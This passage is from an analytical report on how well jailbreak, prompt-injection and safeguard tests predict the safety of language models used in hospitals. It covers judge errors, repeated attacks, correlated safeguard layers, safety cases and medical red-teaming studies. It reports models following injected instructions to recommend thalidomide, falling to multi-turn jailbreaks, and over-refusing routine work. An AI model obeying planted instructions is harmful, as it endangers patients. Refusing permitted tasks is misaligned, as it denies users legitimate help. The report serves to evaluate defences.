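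The other new measure checks whether a model can refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which applies common adversarial techniques. A model's score is a weighted average of its refusal rate on harmful requests and its answer rate on similar harmless ones, with more weight on the refusal rate.

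Two different models can get the same score. If refusing harmful requests counted for two thirds of the score and answering harmless ones for one third (invented weights), a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score about 89, and so would one that refuses 90% and answers 88%. The first might be the better choice for a public chatbot and the second for a toxicology department, so a buyer needs to see both rates.

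The index deliberately starts with harms that almost everyone condemns. It leaves out data privacy, one of a hospital's main concerns, because the right answer depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without safety classifiers. This fairly represents what a misuser could do with a downloaded copy, but it may understate the safeguards of a hospital that runs an open-weight model with its own classifiers.

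A high refusal rate doesn't show that a model recognises danger. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that looked like real research but concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. A model that refused 74% of routine tasks would be nearly useless to a laboratory, and a misuse score alone wouldn't reveal this.

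All these scores go out of date quickly, sometimes without a new version of the model. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated tests of how models respond to 542 biology prompts. Between early October and early November, most models' results barely moved, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of the harmless prompts to about 57%. That change helped biologists, but the share of hazardous prompts a model refuses could change in the same way. A hospital that tests a model before buying it would need to keep testing it afterwards.

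### How reliable the judges are

People can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so testers use other language models to decide which attacks succeeded. FAR.AI compared its automated judge's decisions with people's on 600 responses. The judge counted 2.3% of harmless responses as successful jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real ones.

These misses make FAR.AI's 75% threshold much stricter in practice. Because the judge overlooks nearly a quarter of successes, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third, so an attack that worked every time would score only about 67% and fail to count as universal. That miss rate was estimated from only 60 real successes, and it can't hold for every attack, since ten passed the threshold for Grok 4.3 in biology. Still, the misses weaken the finding that random search produced no universal jailbreak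 in biology for any of the four flagship models. In cybersecurity, where the judge missed only 11.4%, an attack needed to work on about 85% of requests.

Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks but argue that this doesn't change how the models compare. That seems right where the differences between models are large. They read 100 responses each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found no successful jailbreaks, so jailbreaks the judge missed are unlikely to explain the good results of those developers' models.

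To reduce errors, Franco used five judge models from different companies and counted an answer as harmful only if four of them agreed. Their ratings differed widely, with GPT-6 Astra Pro rating 66.5% of the 6,840 answers harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least three | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
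| At least four | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All five | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 ranks best under every judging rule, but whether Fable 5.1 is worse than Opus 4.8 depends on the rule. Attack success rates also change several-fold between rules, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

A judge can also miss a harmful answer that opens harmlessly. About a fifth of the answers that Franco's panel of judges confirmed as harmful began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then supplied what the attacker wanted. The panel reviewed only answers that a first, quicker judge had flagged, so it couldn't correct that judge's misses. The true success rates are probably higher than Franco reports, unless the judges also counted many harmless answers as harmful, which nobody has checked on a large scale.

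### Who pays for the tests

Several of these testers sell security products or work with model developers. Gray Swan is a commercial security company, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it is offering $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. Cisco also sells security products, and alarming results can help it find customers. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks developed with Nvidia and Microsoft, which both build models, and with support from other companies including Cisco and Gray Swan. FAR.AI is a nonprofit, but it and AISI work with some of the developers they test, who can give them access and fix the problems they find.

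None of this shows that the results are wrong, and agreement between testers with different interests is stronger evidence than any one score. When F5 (2026), another security vendor, added Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 to its own index in August, Fable 5 ranked at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, as in FAR.AI's test. Combining the scores into a single measure of safety is harder. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

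### What the scores establish

The evidence is strongest for differences between developers. In July 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models were much harder to break with widely available attacks than Google's and SpaceXAI's, and errors in judging are too small to explain the gap. Google may have narrowed the gap since then. Gemini 4 Neon's scores on Gray Swan's tracker, where higher is worse, are only about two to four times those of GPT-6.2 Astra, but no one has published results for both generations of models on the same test.

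Safeguards also vary by domain, but the pattern is less consistent. AISI found the most progress in biology, and FAR.AI's results agree, subject to the reservation about its judge. On Gray Swan's test, however, GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed twice as often for biological misuse as for chemical misuse. Fable 5.1's safeguards held up well against cybersecurity requests but failed on 45.6% of requests about psychological manipulation. This fits Davies's view that safeguards are stronger where developers invest more in them, and it means that good scores for weapons and hacking are weak evidence of protection against other harms.

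Measured robustness depends at least as much on the type of test as on the model. The best models now stop nearly all fixed attacks of familiar kinds, so they should stop someone who copies an old jailbreak from a forum. They still fail on several requests in a hundred against automated attackers that adapt. A hospital or utility can use these scores to rule out the most weakly defended models, but it can't treat a 2.9% break rate as the chance of a harmful incident, because the testers chose the attacks and nobody knows how often real attackers will try or how skilled they will be.

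## Whether tests can show that failures are rare enough

Gray Swan's break rate of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse is the rate per attempt. A hospital or regulator needs to know how often serious failures will happen over years of use, sometimes against people who try repeatedly. Estimating this from the per-attempt rate requires three assumptions that rarely hold: that attempts are independent, that the tests resemble later use, and that safeguards don't fail together.

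### Repeated attempts

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. At *p* = 1.4%, an attacker has a 13% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 76% chance in a hundred.

This can be too pessimistic, because weaknesses tend to cluster in a few requests. Suppose a model's safeguards always hold on 90% of harmful requests but fail 14% of the time on the rest. The average failure rate for a single attempt is still 1.4%. But an attacker who picks a request at random and tries it ten times has only about an 8% chance of succeeding at least once, and a hundred attempts raise that to only 10%. The clustering doesn't help against someone who already knows which requests are weak, since ten attempts at one of those have a 78% chance of at least one success.

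Measurements of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often very strong prompt injections succeeded in a Gray Swan benchmark.

| Attempts | Measured success | Success if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred. More than a third of the targets withstood all hundred attempts, although the formula predicts that almost none would.

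Attack success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reports that when the next version, Opus 4.6, operated a graphical interface, single attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% success rate would almost certainly produce at least one success in 200. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, so an average over the two settings would be misleading about both.

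The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from failed attempts. If each failure made the next attempt 10% more likely to succeed, ten attempts starting at 1.4% would succeed 20% of the time instead of 13%. How much real attackers learn is uncertain. Seeing the model's replies helped the attacker little in the experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, but that attacker was a small language model. A skilled person or a stronger model might make better use of a refusal.

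Testers cannot work out the risk from a persistent attacker using a single-attempt score alone. They have to measure how often attackers succeed within ten, a hundred or more attempts, in the setting where the organisation will use the model.

### What a clean record shows

The rule of three, which FAR.AI used in its cost estimates, gives an upper limit on the failure rate when testers find no failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate at which testers would still have a 5% chance of seeing no failures. That rate is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

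The resulting limit for 1,000 trials without a failure is 0.3%. Timm and colleagues could have assembled more than 100 million attacks, so even within that limit, about 300,000 of them could be universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

A run of trials without failures also supports only limited predictions. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees *n* trials without a failure, should expect the next *n* to be free of failures with probability (*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1), which is about 50% for large *n*. A thousand trials without a failure are therefore decent evidence that the next ten will have none, but they leave about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next thousand.

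Both calculations apply only if future trials come from the same source as past ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 46% of those an expert put together. Random search was a good guide to where the model was weak, but someone who tested only random attacks would have underestimated the expert's success rate about 25-fold.

Sampling works much better for errors that involve no attacker. A hospital can take referral letters it has already received, have the assistant summarise them and ask clinicians to check the results. To show that fewer than one summary in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake, the clinicians must check 30,000 summaries and find none. At five minutes each, that is 2,500 hours of their time. If they find one such mistake, the hospital needs about 47,000 summaries in total to support the same claim.

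An AI judge would be cheaper than clinicians but might miss some failures. If it misses a quarter of them at random, the hospital can compensate by running about a third more trials. But extra trials will not reveal a kind of failure that the judge always misses, such as an omitted allergy.

A hospital may also get a different model from the one it tested. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) reports an experiment on safeguards for agents in which 50 of the 112 batches of requests meant for one model went to a different version from the one Yang had requested. In 36 of those 50 batches, the only sign of the change was a field that recorded which model had answered. A hospital that doesn't keep such records couldn't tell whether its test results still applied.

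### Layers that fail together

Developers layer safeguards because the failure rates are supposed to multiply. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, both miss only 0.01%, or 100 attacks in a million. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

Timm and colleagues compare layered safeguards to an aeroplane that can land after losing an engine. The comparison is good, but it also shows the weakness of the argument. A second engine protects well against a worn part in the first, but much less against a flock of birds that hits both. Reliability engineers call the loss of several components to one event a common-cause failure, and they often describe it with a beta factor, the share of one component's failures that also disable the others.

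Suppose the beta factor for the two layers is 10%. Then a tenth of each layer's 1% miss rate, or 0.1% of all attacks, gets past both layers for the same reason. Each layer also misses another 0.9% of attacks independently, and these misses overlap by chance on 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, of attacks. Together the layers miss about 0.11% of attacks, roughly 11 times the 0.01% expected if all their failures were independent. A third layer with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared 0.1% would get past it too.

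Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If the layers miss with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, both miss with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, the chance that both fail is also about 0.11%. The correlation therefore matters at least as much as the quality of each layer, but developers seldom publish it.

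Yang measured it for checks that decide whether an agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. The test used 1,119 actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. One check used 174 fixed rules to search the text of the action for dangerous patterns. The others used language models as judges.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
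|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges together missed nearly five times as many actions as independent checks would have, a correlation of about 0.43. Two safeguards that each miss 1%, with their misses correlated to that degree, would together miss about 0.44%. Yang estimates that any two judges are equivalent to only about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers if sending an action to a human doesn't count as stopping it. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

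Together, the rules and the judge did about as well as they would if their failures were independent, probably because they work so differently, though Yang cautions that the data don't prove independence. OpenAI had a similar aim in training GPT-6 Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, but both are learned from data, so their failures may overlap more than those of fixed rules and a judge.

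Yang's results also show that a safeguard's own score can be a poor guide to what it adds to the other checks. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but the other checks would have stopped every additional action those rules caught. A safeguard also has to perform well, even if it works differently from the other checks. The rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a set they hadn't been designed for.

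The results also depend on what happens when a check refers a decision to a person. One judge sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review. It missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions if those referrals count as catches, and 9.8% if they don't. A hospital with nobody available to review the cases would get the higher rate, even if the supplier advertised the lower one.

Yang's test involved no attacker who adapted to the checks. Alotaibi and Ahmed included one, but they used older and much smaller models than today's frontier models. Combining separate measurements of six safeguards predicted that 47% of attacks would succeed, but 57% did when the safeguards ran together. A set of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%. The exact rates don't carry over to current models, but the method of prediction underestimated both kinds of failure that matter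 to a buyer.

It isn't clear why safeguards fail together. They may share a flaw, or some cases may be hard for all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute 71% of the association between most of their safeguards on one model, and 34% on another, to the difficulty of the request. Yang's estimates range from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty. The cause matters because a developer can replace a flawed component, but replacing it won't make a case easier if it is hard for every available method.

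Developers also assume independence when they argue that repeated misuse will become visible. If each detection is independent, a monitor that detects 20% of harmful exchanges will miss about 1% of attackers who need 20 of them. But suppose that one attacker in ten writes in a way the monitor never detects, while average detection stays at 20%. About 11% of attackers then go unnoticed. Monitoring is still worth having, but it could miss about ten times as many attackers as it would if detections were independent.

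### The thresholds of safety engineering

Engineers who build protective systems for factories and power stations have numerical targets for failure. IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels. Each level has one target range for protective functions needed at most about once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions in frequent or constant use.

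| Level | Failures when needed (rarely used function) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or constant use) | Clean running time to show the upper end of the hourly band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
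| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

The last column follows from the rule of three at 95% confidence. It shows why engineers don't rely on tests alone, even for ordinary equipment. For software, the standard mostly specifies development and checking methods, which are stricter at higher levels.

People may attack a public model thousands of times a day, so its safeguards are not a rarely used function. The lowest band for rarely used functions therefore doesn't apply to GPT-6.2 Astra, although its 1.4% would seem to fit. Nobody can convert a test score per attempt into failures per hour without knowing how often attacks arrive.

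Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the classic argument about software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered systems that may fail no more than once in ten million to once in a billion missions, and concluded that statistical methods can't establish such rates because the testing would take far too long. Models that extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix faults don't avoid the problem.

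Running several separately written programs and comparing their answers doesn't solve this problem either. It would help if the programs failed independently, but showing that they do would require about as much testing as showing directly that the whole system is reliable. The same difficulty applies to layered safeguards. Yang's test of 560 dangerous actions was large enough to show that two judges' failures overlap heavily, but too small to distinguish a joint failure rate of one in 100,000 from one in a million.

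Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly concluded that engineers may well build software that reliable but usually can't demonstrate that they have. Combining tests with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough for the strictest requirements. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says the immediate prompt for the 1993 paper was a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation.

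Measurement can still be useful at lower levels of reliability. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that a company that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk that measurement would have revealed. Many hospital uses may need only these lower levels. A target of one dangerous summary in 10,000 is demanding but testable, unlike a target of one in a billion.

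Testers can run thousands of copies of a language model at once, which is an advantage over aircraft software. Participants in Gray Swan's November contest sent 5.7 million messages, so it is now feasible to run three million trials, enough to support a failure rate of one in a million. Showing that those trials resemble the situations in which the model will fail is now the harder problem.

### Why an attacker changes the calculation

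A reliability estimate assumes that the future will resemble the test. That is reasonable for a pump, because corrosion doesn't depend on what the last inspection covered. But an attacker who reads about a new safeguard may start looking for a way round it.

Suppose one possible input in a million makes a referral assistant order a dangerous drug. A hospital that receives 100,000 ordinary letters a year would receive such an input about once in ten years. An attacker with access to the same model who tried a million random inputs would have a 63% chance of finding one. They could then put it in as many letters as they liked, and close to 100% of those letters would cause the failure, even if the rate for everybody else's letters was still one in a million.

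The question is therefore how hard the failures are to find, rather than how common they are. If failures become ten times rarer, an attacker searching at random needs about ten times as many attempts to find one, but others can still copy it once it is published. So the speed of repair matters more for these safeguards than it does for the reliability of a pump.

Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety assurance usually considers a system's intended use under specified conditions and leaves out adversarial use. Engineers have traditionally treated deliberate attack as a separate subject. A hospital can reasonably use safety assurance to estimate how often an assistant gets a dose wrong, but it can't apply that estimate to attacks by someone who plants instructions in letters the assistant reads.

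Better attackers also make old test results less informative. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares an automated red-teaming system with the company's public bug bounties, which ran between April and September 2026 and offered people rewards for getting past its biological weapons classifiers. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

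This is partly good news because Anthropic can now find weaknesses before outsiders do. But it also means that a clean result from hundreds of human participants was weaker evidence than it appeared, since it showed only what people of that skill could find in that time. Anthropic set the goal partly because it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate, including government-backed groups. Testers can't sample from attackers who don't exist yet, so no number of trials can put a confidence limit on their success rate.

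### What a safety case adds

If a test score can't establish safety by itself, someone has to explain what else supports the claim that a system is safe. A structured argument that does this is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the UK's nuclear industry in 1965. The system's developers list what could go wrong, assess and reduce each risk, and decide what level of risk is acceptable. They begin the safety case when they start designing the system and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

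A hospital might claim that a hidden instruction in a letter the referral assistant reads can't lead to an opioid order, because the pharmacy software accepts only 12 named antibiotics from the assistant and the assistant has no other way to order drugs. Engineers can check the list and every connection directly, so this part of the case would hold even if the model followed every planted instruction. The hospital would still have to address the risk that the assistant orders an antibiotic the patient doesn't need. For that, it might rely on a sample of past letters and a clinician's check, and it would have to state how many errors it expects to remain.

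Writing the argument down shows which parts depend on the model. The strongest reason for containment is that it replaces a claim nobody can test adequately, that the model will almost never be fooled, with one about ordinary software that engineers can verify. Johnson and Butler similarly argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of aircraft systems is feasible only if engineers design a system to suit it, and that reliability analysis requires them to keep the number of interacting parts low. An assistant with broad access to a hospital's records, email and ordering system is close to the opposite of such a system.

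A safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely justifies a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for frontier AI risk this because they focus on the decision to release a finished model. The argument for safety then tends to be that testers found no serious problem. An aircraft maker, by contrast, has to show how its design decisions reduced the danger, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence.

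Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, argues that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of building a safety case. His concern is reasonable, since a company that must argue for a conclusion has a motive to leave out whatever weakens it. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, collected throughout development. Who is right probably depends on whether anyone outside the company can challenge the argument.

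OpenAI doesn't claim to have reached this standard. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because of the complexity that emerges at each new level of capability. OpenAI believes developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The statement concerns the risks of training, so even a complete safety case of this kind wouldn't show that the model was safe to use for ordering drugs.

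Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or disprove. Cotra is discussing loss of human control over AI, where measurement is especially hard, but the complaint also applies in part to misuse. OpenAI supports its statement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm with many test results, but doesn't give a failure rate that later events could prove wrong.

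### Managing without proof

Defenders of current practice can reply that society has never required this kind of proof. Johnson and Butler report that the UK's aviation regulator certified the Airbus A320 while admitting that it couldn't fully verify the aircraft's software. Regulators approve drugs after trials too small to reveal rare side effects. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular reaction, up to one patient in 1,000 might still have it, so doctors keep reporting side effects after the drug is on sale. Software companies release programs they know contain flaws, then fix the flaws as people find them.

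AI developers increasingly discuss their safeguards in similar terms. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes combining measures that block harm with monitoring, incident response and disclosure. On this view, demanding proof that failures are extremely rare would hold language models to a standard that hospitals don't apply to much of what they already use, and patients would lose the benefits while waiting for that proof.

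The reply is good when a failure does limited damage and someone notices it soon. The number of harmful events is roughly the uses per day, times the failure rate, times the days until somebody finds the problem. If an assistant places 300 orders a day and a fault spoils one in 1,000, a hospital will have had about three bad orders if it finds the fault after 10 days, and about 30 if it takes 100 days. Faster detection can therefore compensate for a higher failure rate, and a hospital can test its detection by planting known errors and counting how many its staff find.

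But monitoring only helps if the failure can be detected. If a summary omits an allergy, nothing reveals the omission until the patient reacts, and even then the doctor may not connect the reaction with the summary. The older systems have also failed seriously in the past. In Panama in 2001, patients died of radiation overdoses caused by poorly engineered software that had US certification. Accepting systems without proof has worked tolerably in many fields, but some of the faults that monitoring revealed had already killed people.

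The comparison with medicine is weakest for deliberate misuse. A drug's side effects don't change to avoid detection, and the first few cases usually give a warning that protects later patients. Someone seeking help with a biological weapon will try to stay hidden, and the first case that monitoring reveals might be the attack itself. Computer security is a closer comparison because it also involves intelligent opponents, but it relies on recovery, such as restoring a hospital's records from backups. That doesn't help patients who died while the records were unavailable.

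## What the evidence from health care shows

Researchers have attacked models that give medical advice, tested them on written cases and tried them with real patients. A model's general robustness seems to carry over partly to attacks in a medical setting, but it is a very poor guide to how often the model makes clinical mistakes.

A developer can make a model much harder to trick without making it much better at medicine. OpenAI reports that between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, refusals of the most severe biology jailbreaks rose from 10.3% to 98.2%, while scores on HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, rose from 57.0 to 58.3 out of 100. The two scales aren't comparable.

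### Attacks in a medical setting

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) simulated 216 conversations between a patient and one of three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Half the conversations included a prompt injection meant to make the model recommend something useless or dangerous. Across the 12 scenarios, the mildest of these recommendations was red ginseng for a chronic condition, and one of the worst was thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy.

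The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%), compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini made it every time under attack, and Claude made it 30 times out of 36. In 69.4% of the attacked conversations, the models kept giving the unsafe advice after the patient asked about safety. The paper reports attack success rates of 91.7% for the extremely harmful scenarios and 93.3% for the next level down. Its list of scenarios implies that these two figures are swapped, though the difference is too small to matter much.

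Those three models are long out of date. In October 2025 the researchers also tried the thalidomide scenario five times on each of three flagship models. With the attack, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times and Claude Sonnet 4.5 four times. Without it, none of them did. Newer models have since replaced these too. OpenAI has reported large gains against prompt injection, but its tests mostly concern planted instructions that make an agent leak data or spend money, so they don't show whether a current model would still recommend thalidomide.

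The attacker in this study also needed a lot of access. In the flagship test, malicious code in the patient's browser altered the message before it reached the model. Someone who controls the browser could instead rewrite the model's reply on the screen, which no safeguard on the model would prevent. The models also usually treated invented research and guidelines as real, which is more worrying because an assistant that searches the web or reads patients' documents could come across such material without anyone tampering with a browser.

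Patients' privacy is at risk as well as their treatment. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that if a model with access to medical records is poorly secured, an attacker could use it to list every patient diagnosed with HIV.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Risks in Deploying Large Language Models*, studied misuse by users. They tested seven models between August and November 2025 on eight subjects in Chinese medical ethics, including organ trafficking, medical bribery and concealing a positive HIV test. When asked directly, the models gave almost no harmful answers. Under multi-turn jailbreaks, 138 of 168 answers (82.1%) were harmful, and 72.6% contained practical guidance. Claude Sonnet 4 failed 38% of the time, GPT-5 63%, and the other five models between 96% and 100%.

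The same models resisted better when the attack was about making a bomb. Huang and colleagues think this is because bombs come up often in training and people agree about them, whereas breaches of medical ethics take many forms. That fits Davies's view that safeguards are strongest where developers have concentrated their effort, and it suggests that a model that scores well on weapons won't necessarily do as well on medical misuse. But each model's rate comes from only 24 answers, and all seven models are now old. Some of the subjects, such as commercial surrogacy and revealing a fetus's sex, are also legal in other countries, so the 82.1% figure doesn't measure danger to patients.

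*CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, with about 18,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, discrimination, self-harm and illegal prescribing. The prompts fall into four levels, from harmless to severely harmful, and many are disguised. A model gets a full point for answering a harmless prompt or refusing a harmful one, and partial credit for replying cautiously to the less severe ones. Of 26 models, OpenAI's o4-mini did best with an average of 0.71, and the two worst scored 0.53. All the models did worse on disguised prompts.

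Even the best model, o4-mini, did no better on accuracy or F1 than a model that refused every prompt would. Chen and colleagues started with equal numbers of prompts at each level, so about three quarters are harmful. Refusing everything would therefore score about 0.75 for accuracy and 0.86 for F1, which balances missed harms against false alarms. o4-mini scored 0.74 and 0.85, so it probably refused or hedged on most of the harmless questions, which would make it a poor assistant for a clinic. The models date from 2023 to 2025, but a buyer should make the same comparison with refusing everything on any benchmark that combines the two kinds of error.

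### Averages and single failures

Feier, Kocaman and colleagues tested eleven models on 690 clinical scenarios in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*. Most of the difficulty came from problems that occur in any hospital, such as missing context, conflicting details or unusual wording. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 had similar average scores, 0.973 and 0.979 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4.1 scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-5 never scored below 0.53. A hospital that compared only the averages would miss this difference in safety.

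GPT-5 also did the first round of marking, so its own high score deserves some suspicion. The researchers work for John Snow Labs, a company that sells medical AI software. People checked about 10% of the answers, including all those to high-risk scenarios, and made most of their corrections in cases such as suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions. GPT-5 had scored replies too highly when they sounded sympathetic but left out a necessary safety step. On tasks about fairness, changing the patient's demographic details raised errors by 10–20%.

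Feier and colleagues found that models that resisted adversarial prompts didn't reliably give fairer advice, and that some models with strong safety training invented more facts under pressure. The eleven models they tested are all out of date now, and newer ones may have fewer complete failures. But a test of 690 scenarios is too small to show that complete failures are rare enough for a hospital that handles hundreds of thousands of cases.

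### Missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health tool for consumers, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it had advised too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, for a total of 960 answers. The tool recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients close to respiratory failure or with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

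ChatGPT Health also overstated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Isaac Kohane, a Harvard researcher, said in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* that models are "least safe at the clinical extremes".

Lack of knowledge doesn't explain every error. Digital Health Insights describes a case in which ChatGPT Health correctly explained the danger of early respiratory failure and then advised the patient to wait. Refusal training and misuse classifiers can't prevent this error, because the patient's question is legitimate.

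In borderline cases, the tool was also more likely to change its recommendation when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. The odds of a change were 11.7 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), so the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain.

As a safeguard, ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a crisis message when somebody expresses suicidal thoughts, but the message appeared unpredictably. It appeared more often when the person had not described a specific method than when they had, even though people with a specific method in mind may be in more immediate danger.

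The study tested one product on deliberately difficult written cases in early 2026, so 52% is not the rate at which real users with emergencies get bad advice. But even a much lower rate could affect many people. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* cites an OpenAI figure of around 40 million people a day using ChatGPT for health advice.

Newer models do better, at least on lung problems. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, compared three models on 150 answers each, 50 of them to high-risk cases.

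| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable advice, all cases | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Too little urgency, all cases | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Acceptable advice, high-risk cases | 84% | 72% | 62% |
| Too little urgency, high-risk cases | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Far too little urgency, high-risk cases | 2% | 6% | 10% |

All three models underestimated urgency more often in the high-risk cases than overall. ChatGPT's 8% is only four answers out of 50, so its true rate could be from about 2% to 19%. Each model's maker now has a better one.

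OpenAI's model did best here, followed by Google's and then Grok, the same order as in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests. Companies that invest more in defending their models may also invest more in the quality of medical answers, which would be a second reason for robustness and clinical safety to go together. However, two rankings of three companies would match by chance one time in six.

Accuracy figures for triage also depend heavily on the mix of cases. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models were right 89.11% of the time. Half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so sending every patient to hospital would have been right half the time and missed no emergencies. The models generally recognised the emergencies but more often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home, so their accuracy could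 be lower in practice if most real patients have minor problems.

### False beliefs and missing facts

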